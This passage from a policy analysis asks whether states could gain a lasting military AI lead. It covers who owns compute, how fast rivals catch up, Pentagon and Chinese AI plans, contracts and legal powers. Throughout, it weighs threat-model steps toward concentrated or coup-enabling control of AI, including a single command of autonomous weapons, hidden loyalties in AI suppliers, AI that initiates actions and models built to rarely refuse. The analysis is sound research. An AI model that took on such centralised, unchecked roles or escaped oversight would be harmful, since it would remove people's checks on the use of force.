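These six cases are too few to forecast whether a military lead in AI would last, and they were included because they are famous or resemble AI in some way. If only the atomic bomb counts as a lasting lead, the rate is one in six. Larger collections have similar problems. Ding and Dafoe cite a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that does not mention electricity.

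Failed projects also leave poor records. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, then stopped funding it because a new office director had concluded that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to DARPA's files, and found better documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements. If a large, publicly announced programme is this hard to study, a small, secret one that failed may leave no records.

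The table may also omit leads that were successfully kept secret. GCHQ disclosed its work in 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery, partly because he was about to give a public talk on related research. By then the methods were in use worldwide. If nobody outside GCHQ had rediscovered them, it might still be keeping them secret, and the table would not include its lead.

These gaps could change the success rate substantially in either direction. If historians have missed ten secret projects and all ten failed, the rate falls from one in six to one in 16, about 6 percent. If all ten succeeded, it rises to 11 in 16, about 69 percent. The cases show how leads arise and end, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a lasting lead is.

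### What is different now

The greatest difference between AI and earlier military technologies is that private firms lead AI development. The US government paid for the atomic bomb, SAGE and Strategic Computing, and could set their goals even when universities and companies did the work. Companies now develop frontier models largely with private money and sell them to millions of customers, so the Pentagon is one buyer among many. AI is much closer in this respect to electricity, which private firms also led. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, complained in 1896 that most of the Navy's best electricians had left for civilian jobs.

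Software also spreads through an organisation more easily than machinery. SAGE needed hardened four-storey buildings, each with one of the largest computers ever made, whereas a ministry that already has networks and data centres can give a new model to every command within days. Worldwide reach, which took decades to build in the age of electricity, could come almost at once, though people may take years to learn to use the model well.

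Governments can still take control of privately led technologies in an emergency. During the First World War, American companies generated the electricity that arms factories needed. The War Industries Board, a federal agency, restricted civilian use in important industrial areas to leave more for war production. Ding and Dafoe mention this as evidence of how much the war depended on electricity. It is also a precedent for a state redirecting a general-purpose technology that it neither invented nor owned, and a state could do the same with compute.

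## Measurement: who holds the computing power, the money and the models

A government that wanted to redirect AI computing power today, as the War Industries Board redirected electricity, would find that a few companies own most of it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The industry calls these five American companies hyperscalers, and all except Meta rent out computing power to other organisations.

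### How researchers count the chips

No public register lists who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership from sales. It uses the revenue that Nvidia and other chipmakers report to estimate the number of chips sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending reports. It converts different kinds of chip into H100-equivalents according to their peak speed. Because many inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation with many plausible combinations of values and reports the middle result, usually with a range.

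The result could easily be wrong by several percentage points. In another post, Epoch AI put the same five companies' share at about two-thirds. The count includes some chips that have left the factory but aren't running yet, and omits chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia, which is small compared with the hundreds of billions the industry spends each year. On either estimate, five companies own a clear majority. Armed forces, Chinese firms, smaller cloud companies and all other owners hold the rest.

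For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched public sources for machines that used AI chips and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when they opened. They found about 500. Companies owned less than 40 percent of the total performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and joint projects made up the rest. The military share must be smaller than 15 percent, since that figure includes universities and civilian agencies.

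The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one large new machine can change the totals. Pilz and colleagues think they may have underestimated the shift to private ownership because governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are an exception, so some of their machines are probably missing from the dataset. But a machine as large as the leading private one would be hard to hide. In March 2025 the leading private machine was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which used as much power as 250,000 American homes.

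In 2019 the leading supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge, one of the sites of the Manhattan Project. In 2025 the largest known public supercomputer was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and it had 22 percent of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company machines had grown 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones.

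The gap then widened. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. El Capitan has the power of roughly 44,000, or 3 percent of that. China's large machines are also much smaller than the largest American one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100s, about 5 percent of Colossus 2.

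### How concentrated the leading labs are

The companies that own computing power are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading AI developers use for research, training and serving customers. One of the five is SpaceXAI, xAI's successor within SpaceX.

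Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share of a market and add up the results. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market with only one firm scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
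| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The index is about 2,220, and the US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But five firms of equal size would score 2,000, so the score is high mainly because the calculation includes only five labs, none of which is far ahead of the rest.

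If the government merged the five, the index would rise to 10,000 and the new project would have about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate OpenAI would reach the same size on its own in about 11 months. This fits Epoch's earlier estimate that pooling American compute would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. The project also couldn't use all its compute for research without cutting off customers. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025.

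The figures behind the index are uncertain. Google DeepMind's true total could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI. Epoch AI has so far covered only American developers, which leaves out every Chinese lab.

The index also leaves out most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. The five labs would then have used 38 percent of the total. Calculated as fractions of world compute, their shares would add only about 325 points to the index. But the labs' share is growing. The same article calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would have about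 80 percent within five years.

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth. If the other three hyperscalers split the rest of the group's 71 percent share equally, the five would add about 1,150 points to a worldwide concentration index. Rival labs can also depend on the same owner. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has signed contracts with both. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus from a competitor. An order to one large cloud company could therefore affect several labs that look independent in the table.

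No index of this kind measures how many people inside a company or a government could direct the compute.

### What armed forces spend

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, most of it for drones. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI expected the whole industry's spending on chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about as much as the White House requested for all of national defence in fiscal 2026.

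The Pentagon could increase its autonomy budget several times over and still spend far less than the leading AI companies on computing power, as long as most of the money buys vehicles. But an army can pay to use a frontier model without funding its development. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with leading AI companies were capped at $200 million each, less than half a percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The spending gap is therefore good evidence that armed forces aren't building their own frontier models, but not that they lack access to them.

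The Pentagon's traditional suppliers show how a government can concentrate an industry without owning it. The Pentagon wrote in a 2022 report on competition that aerospace and defence had gone from 51 prime contractors (the firms that deal directly with the government on major weapons) to five since the 1990s. If the firms had been equal in size, the concentration index would have risen from about 196 to 2,000. The government encouraged this consolidation. In 1993, Pentagon leaders told company heads at a dinner that budgets were falling and that many of their firms would not survive alone.

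The Pentagon had great influence over those firms because it was their main customer. It has much less over an AI company that earns most of its money elsewhere, and it couldn't get AI labs to merge just by buying less from them. It would need the companies' consent or the legal power to compel them.

### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

A large share of today's compute gives a lasting lead only if others can't soon do the same work with less compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Other estimates it cites range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. This helps every army that can buy or download a model, but not necessarily one that wants to train a model.

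For training, the important figure is how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and the quality of its methods *b*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

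*k* measures how much extra compute helps. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differed in size but used the same training methods. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. If capability *C* stays the same, the log of compute, log *F*, can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year. Since *e*^1.77 is about 5.9, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

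The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. The three Llama families give rates from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family that gives the fastest rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks only at the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. It estimates a 16-fold or 60-fold improvement each year, depending on how it averages the results. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with a range of twofold to 200-fold.

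### How long a rival takes to catch up

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's training compute and learns of better methods as soon as they exist. If methods improve sixfold a year, the rival reaches the leader's present level when the gain in efficiency makes up for the missing compute:

6*ᵗ* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

The answer changes with the rate of improvement and the size of the gap:

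| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rival with 1/10 of the compute | Rival with 1/100 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 80 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, methods don't improve at all and the rival never catches up. If methods do improve, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. Export controls that reduce a rival's compute can therefore delay it, but each further tenfold cut adds only the same number of months.

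These times may be too short for a rival with little compute. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested what caused this gain. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold.

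Most of the explained gain came from two changes that help more as compute increases: the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of new methods would then go mainly to developers that already have a lot of compute. But the largest models tested had about 29 million parameters, far fewer than any frontier model, so the result for large models is an extrapolation. A rival with a tenth of a frontier lab's compute would still have far more than those tests used, and might get most of the benefit.

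### What the released models show

The lag between released models is a more direct test. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

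Of the abilities that matter most to armed forces, hacking is one of the few that researchers have tested separately. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the two models were four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

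AISI also gave the models a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. This comparison is weaker because it draws on only a few simulated networks, none of which had defenders trying to stop the attack. The open models were cheaper to run. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far.

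How far China lags behind the United States depends on what researchers measure. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But most of those benchmarks didn't test hacking. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was still six to seven months behind, near the lower end of Amodei's range.

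Open weights make it harder for any state to keep AI from others, but they can also help a defence ministry that wants to use AI without a supplier's control. A ministry with enough chips can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it on a closed network. It doesn't need a supplier's permission, and no supplier can see what it does. However, the model will be a few months behind the best closed models.

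### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like, and the developer doesn't have to steal the stronger model's weights.

Distillation might explain how Chinese labs stay so close with so little compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to have contributed more than a small part, and credits the company's own work on data, algorithms and training. But a model's performance can't settle the question alone, because it doesn't show how the developer obtained its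 training data.

The dispute affects how much a government could gain by restricting access. If followers depend on distillation, a leading lab could slow them by blocking suspicious customers or keeping its best model private. These restrictions would achieve little if followers mostly do their own research. A lab that kept its best model from all customers would also lose some of the revenue that pays for its compute.

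### Why leaders can stay ahead

While a rival catches up to the leader's present level, the leader keeps advancing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improve sixfold a year, the leader's effective compute (its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows 30-fold a year. If the rival in the earlier example can't get any more chips, it matches the leader's old level after about 15 months, but by then the leader has nearly 80 times the rival's effective compute.

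If the rival's compute also grows fivefold a year, it stays a fixed time behind:

30*ᵗ* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 30 = 0.68 years, or about eight months.

The estimated lag of eight months is close to the seven-month average for Chinese models. The agreement is probably partly luck, since Ho and colleagues' full range would put the lag anywhere from five to 17 months. Still, the estimate shows how a rival can stay only months behind without ever catching up. An eight-month lag would matter more if progress accelerated.

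The lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one lab pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. An average taken late in an era may make the followers look closer than they will be after the next advance. AISI gives a similar warning about its own results. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and it doesn't assume that open models will repeat them as quickly.

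Published comparisons also miss models that labs haven't released. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equal model four months after that, the rival could be up to seven months behind. The gap would be smaller if the rival also used its model internally before release. A government with access to the first lab's unreleased models would have a three-month lead over everyone who has to wait for the public version. States with equal models can still differ in power, because a state with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies to search for weaknesses in enemy networks or control more drones.

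### Private ownership and public command

Together, these measurements make it seem less likely that armed forces will build the first very capable AI themselves. Companies own most of the compute, spend far more on AI and develop the leading models. Armed forces would also find it hard to catch up by building their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to complete, and Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, by the time a ministry had built a match for today's largest private machine, the largest would be six or seven times as powerful.

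For the same reason, a government in a hurry would do better to take over existing machines or buy time on them. It may be able to command machines that are privately owned. In March 2025, about three-quarters of the AI supercomputer performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded was in the United States, within reach of American law and police. The US government would need the cooperation of only a few companies to direct most of the world's AI compute, whether by contract, persuasion or law.

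## Documents: military AI plans, contracts and legal powers

Official documents show what the US government wants from the companies that own most AI computing power, and how it plans to use their models. The most revealing is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In this six-page memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He set up seven projects, each under a single leader, and wanted the first demonstrations within six months.

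### A race with no finish line

Hegseth describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins", and says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims that people intend. If Hegseth meant this, he was accepting less safety in exchange for speed, as competitors do in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. But he doesn't define the term, and the passage is mostly about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI, so he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, the passage is strong evidence for step 2, because a defence leader worried about rivals has told his staff to accept more risk.

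The strategy gives much less support to the extreme version of step 1. Hegseth doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and he expects AI to change warfare over a decade. There is less reason to risk everything on one system in an endless race than in a winner-takes-all contest, but an endless race also never reaches a point where slowing down looks safe.

### Following the companies

Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. This counts against the part of step 3 in which defence leaders get AI first, because the Pentagon would often receive a model after the public did, and rivals could study it in the meantime. The Pentagon would still be ahead of an army that relied on Chinese models, which have trailed American ones by about seven months on average.

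Hegseth thinks data from two decades of American operations gives the US military an advantage that no other military can copy. If he is right, two armies could get quite different results from the same model.

He also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July 2026). These terms remove the supplier's rules as a check on misuse. The law still applies, but many American limits on military AI are policies that the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic refused to drop two of its own limits, which led to a long dispute.

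### Agents, data and authority

Agent Network, the project closest to step 4, is meant to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The phrase "decision support" suggests that officers would still decide, but the strategy contains no rule about when an agent may act alone. Another project, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel.

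Several orders would make separate systems easier to link. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office can direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses its requests must justify the refusal within seven days. Programme managers must buy systems that other companies can connect to or partly replace. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. These orders don't create a global-scale AI system, but routine administrative decisions like them could lead to one.

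The strategy gives little support to the idea of a single command. Hegseth prefers competition among small teams to central planning, and he wants usage figures to determine which projects get money. If the Pentagon followed this advice, it would have many overlapping systems under many different leaders.

### One headquarters for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. The project's leaders planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December. They added that if Congress passed no law, Hegseth could delegate his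 existing powers.

According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. For now, the armed services would keep most of the money for buying drones.

The new headquarters may not direct the weapons in battle. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command that would train forces and develop doctrine, while other commands would run operations (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). One headquarters would then shape how American drones fight, but it would not be the single command described in step 4, because regional commanders would still give the orders.

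The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which officials revised in April 2026 without publishing it, deals more plainly with AI's authority to act. Bloomberg News reporters saw the text, and NDTV carried their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a human currently starts each action, but it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, which is compatible with the doctrine's account of future systems. The doctrine is still unusually direct evidence that fear of rivals could lead a military to give AI more authority.

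### Who can switch the AI off

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Its stated goal is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, wording closer to step 1 than anything in Hegseth's strategy. Its more ordinary practical orders require agencies to buy the best models from several suppliers and allow them to develop their own when commercial ones don't suit a mission.

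Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The ban on outside interference has mixed effects on the danger of a coup. It offers some protection against the hidden loyalties that Forethought warns about, but it also stops a supplier from withdrawing its AI when officials use it illegally. Soldiers, courts, Congress or the AI itself would then have to check those officials.

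### What the companies agreed to

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted, that reporters later obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

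The firms and the Pentagon also agreed to exchange information. The Pentagon could brief the firms on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for AI. In return, they would comment on its AI strategy, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their next models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Eisenhower's warning about a scientific elite capturing policy also seems relevant, since the firms were advising a customer on how to adopt what they sell.

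The Pentagon hoped the exchange would help refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It therefore expected some influence over the technology, even though the contracts were small compared with the companies' spending. The contracts are only part of the money the Pentagon has earmarked for work with AI firms, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) put at more than $5.8 billion for nine firms in one fiscal year.

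Later amendments added more work, but the government redacted the descriptions of it. In an amendment on 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. The amendment also lets OpenAI engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. It has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full.

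Another document from the lawsuit describes OpenAI models for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) recounts the argument over its status:

- A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.
- OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft and OpenAI had rejected it.
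- The Pentagon said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.
- The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

By OpenAI's account, the document shows what the Pentagon wanted rather than what it got. The document is still useful evidence for step 5, because an AI system that rarely refuses would remove one obstacle to misuse. Such a system would also be easier to use for legitimate military work, which ordinary chatbots often decline.

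OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the deal as much more restrictive. The company added terms in March against domestic surveillance of Americans, and it says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. The Intercept concludes that the wording still permits any use the government considers legal. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because so much of the contract is redacted.

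By May 2026 the Pentagon had more AI suppliers. DW lists seven companies that agreed to put their AI on classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. In a report carried by the Miami Herald, a Pentagon official said some had yet to sign formal contracts. Having several suppliers lowers the risk from hidden loyalties, but it also weakens any company that refuses, because the Pentagon can turn to the others.

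### Coordination without ownership

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, superficially resembles the national AI project that Aschenbrenner predicted. TRT World reports that the Energy Department leads it and is building a single platform for science from the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, AI agents and federal data. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gave the department 90 days to list the computing resources it could use, including those of industry partners.

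Hegseth's strategy includes plans for the military to use the mission's platform, and in his June memorandum Trump told the energy secretary to develop AI for national security through the mission. But the mission doesn't merge the AI companies, and the government's own machines are much smaller than theirs. That gap could narrow if Congress approves the administration's 2027 request for government-owned AI infrastructure. The request is for $46 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, which is nearly as much as OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

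The government has also sought earlier access to private models. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models qualify. The scheme allows limits on how officials use the models, so they could get early access for testing without being allowed to use the models in operations.

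On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Despite its name, it is a task force, not a branch of the military, and Trump had begun calling all AI "super intelligence" the month before. Its mandate is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead and protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Hindustan Times names four leaders:

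- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office

The force reports directly to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Two of its four leaders come from intelligence and defence, and its job includes dealing with AI companies. This structure brings policy closer to the president, but coordinating policy is different from commanding AI systems.

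Days earlier, AI companies had accepted voluntary standards in an accord with Trump. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed.

### How Washington could compel a company

If persuasion failed, the government's most useful law would probably be the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of its powers periodically. The president can use it to make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. A cloud company might then have to run military work on chips it had promised to an AI lab. The government can also use the act to demand information from industry. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it in an executive order that made developers report on their largest models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

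The act is best suited to things a company already sells, such as computing time or access to an existing model. It is less clear whether the government could use it to make a company retrain a model without safeguards. Under the act's regulations, a company can reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The company would argue that this covers the retrained model because it is a new product, though the government would probably treat it as the existing product with fewer restrictions.

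Taking over a whole company would be harder. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law to take over AI companies, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners.

Soft nationalisation is the idea that a government could gain much of the control over an AI company without owning it. Shareholders would keep the company, while officials vetted its staff, protected its data centres, influenced its releases and perhaps bought a minority stake. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

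Parts of this arrangement already exist in voluntary form. Trump's June memorandum offers willing AI companies help with vetting personnel and securing data centres, and his executive order creates the early-access scheme. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. A company can still decline, but that becomes harder as it depends more on the government for security and sales. Step 3 could therefore happen gradually, without a recognisable takeover.

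### China's plans and purchases

China's leaders have more direct power over companies. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, they try to move technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping has chaired the commission in charge of it since 2017, and a law passed that year requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. The policy shows that the leadership wants the two sectors to work closely together, and suggests that they were not doing so as much as it had hoped.

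Contract notices are better evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, searched more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Most of the suppliers were private companies rather than state-owned defence firms. The PLA was buying AI for particular tasks, such as analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would fail and steering unmanned vehicles. In a later study of notices from 2023 and 2024, CSET found that state-owned defence firms were still important suppliers, but newer private firms and civilian universities also won contracts.

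These purchases fit the modest version of step 1 and the critics' point that companies hold the technology. They are weaker evidence against a large secret programme, because the PLA doesn't publish its most sensitive contracts. A notice also shows little about how well the equipment works or whether soldiers use it.

In October 2026 the Chinese government published draft export controls on AI technologies. These are relevant to step 3, part of which is keeping a capability from others. Such controls can slow the transfer of unpublished methods, but they can't recall model weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

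### Written limits

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the office responsible for the directive, said in Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

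Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, though lawyers must still check the weapon. In an arms race, leaders could see almost any need as urgent.

Trump's June memorandum required a new version of the directive by early September 2026. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the revision as a chance to tighten definitions that people often confuse. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, which would count the software that selects targets as a weapon in its own right. This matters for a global-scale AI system, which might direct thousands of weapons without counting as a weapon under a traditional definition.

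Other limits vary in how binding they are:

| Document | Limit | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over the use of force | Pentagon policy |
| British policy (2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" | Ministry policy |
| NATO principles (2021) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Political commitment |
| US-China statement (2024) | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
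| Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill | Ways to intervene, fail-safes, records of target selection | Draft law |
| House draft of the same bill | Pentagon must update its own directive | Draft law |
| Bills to ban superintelligence | No development of superintelligence | Proposed law |

The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American, British and NATO wordings. All three depend on the word "appropriate", which leaves much open to interpretation.

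The Senate draft is more specific. Liang explains that it would write the directive's review process into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could no longer claim the power to waive it as a matter of policy. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses. But a proposed budget cut would take away two-thirds of the funding for the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would check the weapons. The bill's future was uncertain in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

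In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden included a similar rule in guidance that accompanied his 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, but Trump's June memorandum rescinded both. The Senate draft would put a narrower rule into law, banning AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but not from choosing nuclear targets. An AI system could still shape the decision by supplying the warning and the options.

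Of the limits in the table, only the bills to ban superintelligence address the extreme version of step 1. The others restrict how armed forces use AI, whatever its level of ability.

### What stays out of sight

Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for the June memorandum. The annexes could describe a far more ambitious programme, or only give the technical details of the public one. Redactions also leave the contracts' terms uncertain, especially those on oversight.

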